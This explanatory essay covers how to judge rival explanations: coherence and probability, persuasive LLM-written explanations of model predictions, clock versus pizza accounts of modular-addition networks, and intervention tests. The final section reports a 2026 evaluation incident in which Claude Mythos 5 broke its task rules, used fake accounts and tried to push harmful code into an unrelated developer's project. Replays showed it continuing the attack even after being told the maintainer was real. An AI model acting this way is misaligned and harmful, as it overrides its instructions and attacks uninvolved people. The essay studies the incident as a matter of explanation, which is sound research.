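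| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance beforehand that all three claims are true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly two are true | 15% | 0% |
| Exactly one is true | 0% | 75% |
| None is true | 75% | 15% |
| **Chance that all are true after three reports from good sources** | **86%** | **93%** |
| **The same after three reports from poor sources** | **37%** | **33%** |

In this example, good sources report 90 per cent of true claims and 9 per cent of false ones, while poor sources report 80 and 40 per cent. The second explanation is more likely to be entirely true if the sources are good, and the first is if they are poor. A measure of coherence based only on how the claims are related must rank the explanations the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

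Erik Olsson reached a similar conclusion in *Against Coherence* (2005) for two witnesses, each of whom may be either reliable or guessing. Both results assume that the sources are independent and have some credibility, and they compare sets of claims that start out equally probable. These conditions favour coherence, so the results don't depend on biased or worthless sources. But the results rule out only a measure of coherence that works for every set of claims. In the example of the two teams, agreement still raised the probability from 31 to 64 per cent.

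### Convincing details

Added detail also makes stories more coherent, which can lead people to overestimate how probable they are. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, 142 students read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. Eighty-five per cent thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

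Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists have replied that people may take "probable" to mean "plausible", or may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. But this reply works less well for another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. A separate group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although neither group saw the other's question, so the first group had no reason to read its question as excluding an invasion.

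People are tempted to add detail to an explanation partly because it can make the explanation fit the evidence better, even though it can also make it less likely to be true. Suppose that 100 models compare latitudes and that 25 of them learned to do so from geography quizzes. Of those 25, 20 phrase their answers like quiz answers, as do 15 of the other 75. A researcher finds one of the models that phrase their answers this way. Under the explanation "it compares latitudes, which it learned from quizzes", the probability of this phrasing is 80 per cent, compared with 35 per cent under "it compares latitudes". But the longer explanation is true of only 20 of the 35 models with this phrasing, while the shorter one is true of all 35.

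Each uncertain detail added to an explanation makes it less likely to be entirely true, even if the detail makes the story more satisfying. This applies only when comparing an explanation with a less detailed version of itself. A detailed explanation can still be much more probable than a short rival, and its details may give researchers more to test.

### Truth and lifelikeness

The psychologist Jerome Bruner wrote in *Actual Minds, Possible Worlds* (1986) that a good argument convinces people of its truth, while a good story convinces them of its lifelikeness. In *The Narrative Construction of Reality* (1991), he added that scientists can weed out ideas by falsification, but narratives achieve only "verisimilitude", the appearance of truth. He found it ironic that people call stories true or false anyway.

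Bruner thought narratives are about characters with beliefs and desires, so a storyteller who makes an object the main character has to give it a mind. Cedro and Martens quote a generated story about a loan decision in which the size of the loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability". The model was a random forest, which combines the results of many sequences of yes-or-no questions about an applicant and does not assess anyone's confidence. Bruner also thought that stories give reasons rather than causes, because a character with certain beliefs might still do almost anything.

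People may accept a story because it seems lifelike, but they can still test it. If the story is that an applicant's age changed a loan decision, a researcher can alter the age and run the model again. Lifelikeness is a greater problem when a claim can't be checked. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) separate a generated story's claims about the data from the assumptions the language model added. They check the claims against the original numbers. For the assumptions, they explore measures such as perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A false assumption can be easy to predict, so perplexity comes closer to measuring lifelikeness than truth.

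### Measuring the quality of a story

Researchers have tested several systems that turn technical explanations of AI predictions into stories. Many start from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input feature. For one loan application, SHAP assigned contributions of +0.13 to the size of the loan, −0.12 to the applicant's age and −0.04 to her renting her home.

Cedro and Martens propose seven automatic measures of how story-like such an explanation is. One shuffles the text's sentences, as Ankersmit's test does with a history, and calculates how much this raises the text's perplexity. In their example, the increase was 52 per cent for a story and 40 per cent for a list. They rejected several older measures because a text full of empty statements, such as "the outcome is what it is", could score as well as a real explanation.

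None of the seven new measures checks whether the story is true either. In one story about the loan application, the applicant's age of 22 reduced the risk while renting increased it. At least one of these claims is false, because SHAP gave both features contributions in the same direction. In another story generated from the same numbers, her age increased the risk.

### Did people become more accurate as well as more convinced?

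Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into plausible, fluent stories. Sixty-six members of the public each read two stories and found them convincing in 93.2 per cent of cases. These readers saw only the stories, so the figure doesn't show that people find stories more convincing than bare explanations, though others have cited it as evidence of this. Thirty-six data scientists who also saw the SHAP values found the stories convincing in 77.8 per cent of cases. Five of them objected that the stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct.

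In a survey about images, 82 people suggested why a classifier had made certain mistakes, such as labelling a lighthouse as a missile, and then read a story by GPT-4. When GPT-4 had information about which part of the image had changed the classifier's answer, people found its story at least as convincing as their own suggestion 75.4 per cent of the time. Without that information, they still did so 66.8 per cent of the time. Much of the stories' appeal therefore didn't depend on information about the classifier.

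Martens and colleagues also measured accuracy. They asked 68 people to play the part of bank employees and answer questions about loan decisions, using either a story or a SHAP chart:

| Task | Correct with a story | Correct with a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
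| Make a loan decision (counted if it matched the model's) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, so the stories helped people understand the explanations. They didn't bring people's decisions closer to the model's, though the model could have been wrong. The survey also didn't test whether the SHAP explanations were true of the model. Stories can also add mistakes. One story in the paper describes a loan applicant as living in his own house, although he is listed in the data as a renter.

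*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 people saw technical charts from seven AI applications, with and without explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised their agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01. The experiment did not test whether they understood the models better. GPT-5.6 Sol had also been instructed to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so it wrote in one explanation that such charts had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. That could increase readers' trust whether or not they understood the rest of the explanation.

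Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether explanations improve accuracy, using language models rather than people as judges. The judges estimated how far off forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use were. They were right 45.0 per cent of the time without a written explanation, 47.9 per cent with one, and 45.8 per cent with an explanation of a different week's forecast. These differences were not statistically significant. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one, and 3.90 with the one for a different week. The explanation of the wrong week also seems to have raised confidence, though its effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

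The researchers then corrupted the data behind some of the forecasts. The judges recognised 30 per cent of these forecasts as unreliable when they had no written explanations, but only 15 per cent when they had them. The explanations also raised the share of good forecasts the judges accepted from 95.0 to 98.3 per cent. The explanations described the corrupted data as if nothing were wrong. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a model and still make a bad prediction look reasonable. People might react differently from these judges.

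In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to how accurately people judged. People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive style didn't increase this further. In an exploratory analysis, explanations also made people follow wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for correct predictions.

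## What evidence can decide between rival explanations of a network?

Fluent explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate, so choosing between rival explanations requires evidence other than fluency. Small networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, are a good test case for which kinds of evidence work. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several explanations of these networks, and later teams have checked earlier explanations against the published networks.

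### Adding on a clock face

Six months after August is February. With the months numbered, 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. The networks often use 59 numbers instead of 12. A network receives two of them, $a$ and $b$, and scores each of the 59 possible answers, $c$. Its output is the answer with the highest score. A researcher can test the network on all 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums.

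In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how one such network does this. It places each number on a circle, at the point

$$E_a = (\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a), \qquad \theta_a = \frac{2\pi k a}{p}$$

where $p$ is the number of hours on the clock and $k$ is a whole number that sets the distance between consecutive numbers. With $k = 1$, the numbers go round in order, as on an ordinary clock. With $k = 17$ and 59 hours, each number is 17 places on from the one before. The network then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

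$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Finally, it compares the resulting point with each candidate:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}(c) = \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

For 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, the angles are 240° and 180°, and the points are (−0.50, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The two formulas give the point (0.50, 0.87), which lies at 60°, where the 2 is.

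Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock and reported that some networks use a different one, which they named the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points. The average of the points for 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies in the direction of 210°, where the 7 is. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. The circle is divided into slices, and the slice that contains the average determines the answer. The score is

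$$Q_{\text{pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

The extra factor is the distance from the centre of the circle to the average of the two points. It is 1 if the points coincide and 0 if they are directly opposite each other.

### The observation that separated the clock from the pizza

A well-trained network of either kind gets nearly every sum right, so its answers don't show which procedure it uses. But the two formulas give the right answer different scores. All the sums in this table equal 2 on a 12-hour clock:

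| Sum | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

A pizza's score depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are, but a clock's doesn't. A pizza with a single circle can't add 10 and 4, because their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 9 and 3 is also the centre, but they add up to 0.

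Zhong and colleagues compared two designs of network on a 59-hour clock. One had ordinary attention, which sets how much information to carry from each position according to the inputs and can therefore multiply them. The other had constant attention, which can only add the two points. To measure how little the score depends on the distance, they calculated

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same } a - b}{\text{its spread among all pairs}}$$

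where the spread is the standard deviation. If the distance fully determines the score, $q$ is 0. The network with constant attention had a $q$ of 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention had a $q$ of 0.85.

*The Clock and the Pizza* also calculates how the scores would change if either point moved slightly. A pizza's score depends only on the sum of the two points, so moving either one has the same effect. In a clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The effects of moving each point had an average similarity of 99.4 per cent with constant attention and 33.4 per cent with ordinary attention.

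When the researchers reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent. If nobody had thought of the pizza formula, 75 per cent might have seemed like good support for the clock formula.

The reduction to one circle was also a test that the pizza account could have failed. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and to zero at particular distances between $a$ and $b$, as the formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4 per cent, because two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another.

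### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed a single account of all these networks, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets people break a sum on a large clock into sums on smaller ones. For example, 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so on a 12-hour clock the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is on both lists.

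Each list is a coset, like those in the networks that multiply permutations. But clocks with 53 or 59 hours have no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues found that units respond instead to approximate cosets, sets of numbers close together on one of the circles. Each circle narrows down the answer, and several together determine it. They proved that the number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with the number of hours, and counts from trained networks matched this.

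This account doesn't contradict the other two. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits could each implement their algorithm. The account is more abstract, so it fits more networks, including some with four layers, but it doesn't determine how any one of them combines its inputs.

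### A disc in both networks

In December 2025, much the same team made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the first-layer units by circle and examined the sums that enter the units, before ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Earlier work had found that these sums nearly all have the form

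$$N(a, b) = \cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$$

where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed for each unit. If both phases equal $\phi$, this becomes

$$N(a, b) = (\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

The expressions in brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average. Every unit in the group therefore depends on $a$ and $b$ only through that average, and the sums for all 3,481 pairs form a flat disc. If the two phases are unrelated, the units depend on four numbers instead of two, and the sums form a torus, the surface of a ring.

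Both published networks had the disc, and in each, two components (independent directions of variation) explained more than 99 per cent of the variance. Another design, which kept the two inputs separate instead of adding them, had a torus, and four components each explained about 25 per cent of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

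The points fill a disc, which counts against the clock. A clock would put 7 + 7, 8 + 6 and 9 + 5 at the same point on the rim, while these networks put such sums at different distances from the centre. The units in the supposed clock network were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as the mark of a pizza. The 99 per cent figure alone doesn't count against the clock, because a clock's circle is also flat and would need only two components.

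But Zhong and colleagues had found that the distance between $a$ and $b$ made little difference to that network's final scores. The mathematics of a simpler network shows how both findings could be true. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyse networks that add their inputs and then square the sum instead of applying ReLU. With equal phases, the square is

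$$N(a,b)^2 = 2\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right)\big[1 + \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b + 2\phi)\big]$$

Squaring a pizza's sum therefore produces the clock's $\theta_a + \theta_b$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance. He et al. found that each unit's output weights have twice the phase of its input weights, which matches the $2\phi$ in the formula. They also found that the units' phases are spread evenly, so their errors cancel.

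Suppose such a network used all 29 possible circles of a 59-hour clock equally. The factors for the right answer would add up to 29 if $a = b$ and to 14.25 for every other pair. A network can therefore use the pizza algorithm on each circle and still have final scores that hardly depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$. Real networks with attention use far fewer circles, so this doesn't fully explain the published clock network, but it shows that we can't infer what happens in the first layer from the final scores.

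The conclusion that clocks don't occur naturally seems too strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in their appendix that ordinary attention acts as a weak multiplier and that a few first-layer units do contain a term in $a + b$. The appendix also gives results for Zhong and colleagues' measures on many newly trained networks. Judged by the phases of their units, the two designs were less than a fifth as far apart as either was from the torus design. Judged by how the scores respond to movements of the two points, they were more than half as far apart as either was from the torus design. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter paper by the same team, makes the more moderate claim that both designs have pizza-like units in the first layer and clock-like terms in later layers and in the final scores.

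Zhong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. The work by He and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because their networks add the two inputs by design and so couldn't multiply them before the first layer, as a clock does.

### What survived

Most of the original individual claims have held up. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. However, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that the input weights of some ReLU networks look more like square waves, which jump between two values, than smooth ones.

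| Claim | Later findings |
|---|---|
| The networks place numbers on circles | Confirmed repeatedly |
| Each first-layer unit works mainly with one circle | Confirmed, though its weights may form a square wave |
| The final scores depend on $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$ | Confirmed |
| Networks with constant attention add the two points | Confirmed |
| Networks with ordinary attention multiply coordinates before the first layer of units | True of a few units but not of most |

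The claim in the last row is a connecting claim because it is about how the circles lead to the answer, so finding more circles would not have exposed the mistake.

These results are about small networks trained only to add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three large language models use the clock algorithm. Its main evidence is that they represent $a + b$ as a helix, a curve that goes round in circles while moving forward. This is good evidence of how the models represent the answer, but weaker evidence of how they compute it, because the pizza algorithm also produces a vector that points in the direction of $a + b$.

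A language model may answer a question about months without using a 12-month clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a general addition module that works on circular representations of numbers. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the model has no separate clock for the months and uses the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

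### Predicting new results

Testing a network on sums left out of its training couldn't distinguish between the clock and pizza explanations, because both give the same answer to nearly every sum. They differed in their predictions about the size of the network's scores and what happens when a researcher removes all but one of the network's circles.

An explanation can also describe a network's weights correctly but mispredict its behaviour. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* examined networks whose training data contained so many wrong answers that they never learned to add reliably. The researchers extracted the phases from such networks and used them to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.40 per cent for the originals. This is strong evidence that the originals contained much of the structure needed for addition. But anyone who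 used the explanation "it adds by combining phases" to predict the originals' answers would nearly always have been wrong.

### Interventions and dormant pathways

Interventions can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions for every ordinary run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. Two units, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The network still works if a researcher switches off either unit, so a circuit containing only $A$ and a circuit containing only $B$ both pass that test. But if the input is 0 and the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the output becomes 1, while the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead refutes the circuit containing only $A$, which leaves the circuit with both units.

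Some interventions can mislead, however. In 2023 a dispute began over swaps that change a direction, meaning a fixed combination of several units, instead of a single unit. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a network with three hidden units that simply returns its input. The units $h_1$ and $h_3$ copy the input, $h_2$ is always 0, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. A researcher runs the network on 1 and then on 5, and copies the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the second run into the first without changing the difference between them:

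| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1 after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The swap changes the output exactly as if the input had been 5, because it changes $h_2$ and so activates a pathway that is normally dormant. In normal use, $h_2$ never varies and $h_1$ has no effect on the output, so all the information passes through $h_3$. The result of the swap could wrongly suggest that the network carries its input through the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$.

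Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and repeating the swap. Here that leaves only $h_2$, which is 0 in both runs, so the second swap changes nothing, which shows that the first result was an illusion.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024, arguing that sensible explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the illusions reported in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The reply is partly convincing. Networks often spread information over many units, and later layers may ignore part of it, so a direction isn't wrong just because it includes an ignored part. But this doesn't justify the explanation of the three-unit network, where the swap works only if $h_2$ does something that it never does otherwise.

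More recent work focuses on how researchers search for directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from the odd result that changing one part of a model's state often has a greater effect than replacing the whole state. On the CausalGym benchmark, the learned directions had a median score two to three times that of the whole state. In another experiment, a single direction for a text's sentiment scored 109.8 per cent, while copying the whole state scored exactly 100.

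They prove that if a researcher divides the state into independent parts, the parts' effects approximately add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if other parts have opposing effects. In the three-unit network, copying the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$ raises the output by 4, copying their difference lowers it by 4, and copying $h_3$ raises it by 4. These effects add up to 4, the same as the effect of copying all three units. But a search that only maximizes the effect can find a direction that raises the output by 8.3, more than twice as much as copying the whole state.

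Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the same idea on fourteen language models. Directions trained to make the desired answer as probable as possible had far larger effects just before the output than the whole state did. When they instead trained the directions to match the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not, by itself, better evidence that a direction carries a concept.

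Comparing a direction with the whole state wouldn't have caught the illusion in the three-unit network, because that swap raised the output by exactly the right amount, so Makelov and colleagues' check is still necessary. Even with both checks, a researcher may not have tried the interventions for which two explanations predict different results, and in a large model it may be hard to know which ones those are.

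### Simplicity

Scientists often choose the simpler of two explanations that pass the same tests. This can go wrong even in the network with two copying units. A circuit with one unit is simpler than a circuit with both and reproduces every ordinary run, but the interventions show that it is incomplete. Simplicity is also no basis for choosing between $A$ and $B$, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that no other preference that treats the two units alike can decide between them.

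The procedure that is simplest for a person to follow may not be the simplest for a network to compute. Someone judging by how easy the procedure is to follow would favour the clock, because adding angles is more familiar to most people than finding the pizza slice that contains an average. But the clock requires multiplying the inputs, while the pizza needs only an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute. Zhong and colleagues suggested that networks without a bias towards multiplication may therefore be more likely to learn the pizza.

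A single account of many networks can also be simple because it replaces several explanations. McCracken and colleagues' algorithm replaces separate explanations for "clock" and "pizza" networks. But it is simpler partly because it omits the step on which those explanations disagree, and that omission gives no reason to choose between them. Simplicity is more useful as a limit on how freely researchers may translate between a network and an explanation.

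### Mappings that can fit anything

To use swap tests for causal alignment to check whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. The mapping is easy to state if each step corresponds to one unit. But information may be spread over many units, so researchers often train a more complicated mapping. It converts activations into new coordinates, where researchers make the swap, and then converts them back.

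*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under mild conditions, researchers can perfectly align any algorithm with any network if they put no limit on the mapping's complexity. One condition is that different inputs lead to different activations in every layer. The mapping can then recover the whole input from the activations, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose activations that lead to the required output. A 59-hour network with different activations in every layer for each of its 3,481 input pairs could therefore align perfectly with either the clock or the pizza algorithm, whatever algorithm it actually used.

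Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings in practice, using two tasks. The first was to decide whether the items in two pairs are equal in both or unequal in both. The second was the name task that Chen and colleagues used with GPT-2. The alignments were almost perfect even for networks with random weights, which hadn't learned either task. The mappings also worked on inputs that weren't in their training data, so they hadn't merely memorised the examples.

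A near-perfect swap score therefore rules out very little unless researchers limit the mapping. They usually allow only linear mappings, which can only rotate, stretch and add the activations. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed rule for how much complexity is too much. Even linear mappings aren't always reliable. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Sutter and colleagues' observation that a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, perhaps because the mapping had learned part of the task.

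### Comparison with random networks

More generally, random networks can show whether a method produces explanations regardless of what a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested so many spots that some were bound to appear to respond by chance, and they hadn't corrected for this.

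The proposed remedy is to apply a method to the trained network and to $B$ copies with random weights. If $r$ of the random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

$$\frac{1 + r}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 random copies does as well, this is about 0.01. If 20 do, it is about 0.21, and the result is no longer surprising.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three tests, each comparing a trained model with 100 random copies. In the first, a simple classifier used the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer did it do significantly better than it did on the random copies. In the second, the classifier identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and did better on the trained model than on the random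 copies only at the middle layers.

In the third test, which is closer to the question about Rome and New York, the researchers predicted the coordinates of places from a language model's activations. The model's stored representations of words alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates. After the researchers passed these representations through layers with random weights, about 38 per cent was still predictable from the last layer. Being able to predict a city's latitude from a layer's activations is therefore poor evidence that the layer computed it. Predictions from the final layers were clearly better for the trained model than for the models with random weights, which suggests that the trained model's layers add some geographical information.

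An explanation that fails to beat random networks isn't necessarily false. The layers that failed the test on parts of speech did contain the information, but so did the words themselves. Beating random networks doesn't decide between rivals either. A random network uses neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm, so both explanations would easily do better on a trained network than on random ones. A more useful test is to compare trained networks that should differ if one of the explanations is right, as Zhong and colleagues did by changing the attention.

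### Stating the question first

Researchers also talk past each other when they test different claims under the same name. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose that they specify exactly which quantity would answer their question, which interventions they allow, and which explanations the evidence would leave undecided. They use a ladder with three rungs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced:

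- **Association:** do the scores for right answers vary with the distance between $a$ and $b$?
- **Intervention:** does accuracy fall at certain distances if someone removes all but one circle?
- **Counterfactual:** would the network have got this particular sum right if one more circle had been present?

Evidence for a claim on one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. For example, researchers often changed a behaviour by changing a circuit, then called it "the" circuit for that behaviour, although another circuit might have worked too. The survey was a pilot, and its results depended on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

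Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without additional assumptions. This seems too pessimistic for some questions about small networks, because a researcher can run the same input again with one activation changed and observe the effect. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts. Changing the "refusal" activation in a language model tests the effect of that activation, but whether it represents refusal depends on what else changes with it.

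Some researchers prefer to judge explanations by whether they help with a practical task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task gives little reason to expect success elsewhere unless that success rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on others.

The clock dispute might have been shorter if people who called a network a clock had always said what they meant. The claim could mean that the distance between the numbers makes little difference to the final scores, which Zhong and colleagues' measurement of 0.85 supports. It could also mean that the network multiplies coordinates before its first layer of units, and the disc is strong evidence against that.

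Researchers who state the question beforehand can still choose one that suits their favourite explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes this problem with its own, similar proposal and recommends only that researchers report their choice. A reader can then see, for example, that a search considered only the clock and pizza algorithms, and treat that restriction as an assumption rather than a discovery.

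## Can a transcript show why a model acted as it did?

Researchers could test the rival clock and pizza explanations of how a network adds by changing its activations. When an AI agent breaks a rule, people mostly want to know what it was trying to do, and they usually have only a transcript. The rival explanations are about motives. Perhaps the model wanted something it shouldn't have pursued, misread its instructions, played a role, or thought it was being tested.

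An explanation can mention a motive without implying that the model has feelings. For example, "It attacked in order to finish its task" implies that the model would have acted differently if the attack had been useless for the task. Researchers can test such a claim by restarting the model from the same transcript with one fact changed, as two organisations did in 2026 after a serious incident.

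### An attack on a stranger's software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The models had taken 19 forbidden actions on the real internet across 10 of 122 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

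UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then wrongly concluded that it could reach the test network through a public software project owned by a developer with no connection to the test. It tried to get harmful code into the project and used fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

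The task's instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the flag, so a model that obeyed them had almost no chance of succeeding. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with faulty instructions of this kind.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. This made an innocent explanation possible. In August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". The transcript fitted several explanations, which make different predictions:

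| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Mistake: the model took the maintainer for part of the exercise | Good evidence that the maintainer is a real outsider should stop the attack |
| Misreading: it thought the rules allowed the attack | A clear statement of the rules should stop it |
| Role: it played the attacker that the exercise seemed to call for | It should behave differently if the same task comes without the role |
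| Suspicion: it thought someone was testing its conduct | Its reasoning should mention the suspicion |
| Pursuit of the flag: it was set on completing the task | Facts about the victim should matter little, but learning that the attack can't reach the flag should stop it |
| Momentum: it continued because it had begun | The same information should have more effect before the attack than during it |

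Some of these explanations are compatible. For example, a model could start an attack by mistake and continue through momentum. But "it was an honest mistake" and "it would have attacked whatever the evidence" can't both be true, because they imply different things about what the model would have done with better information.

### Replaying the incident

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the system periodically replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's technical report on the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited one such summary to change the information the model had. They did this at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. In every version of the summary, they replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added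 up to 16 clarifications, indicating in different ways that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

From there Mythos 5 continued for up to 50 turns. Another model made up realistic results for its actions, and nothing reached the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16. They counted the attack as continuing if the model carried out, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

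The clarifications made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The true rate could be somewhat lower, since a rate of 89 per cent would produce this result about one time in 20, but the mistake explanation predicts a steep fall. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

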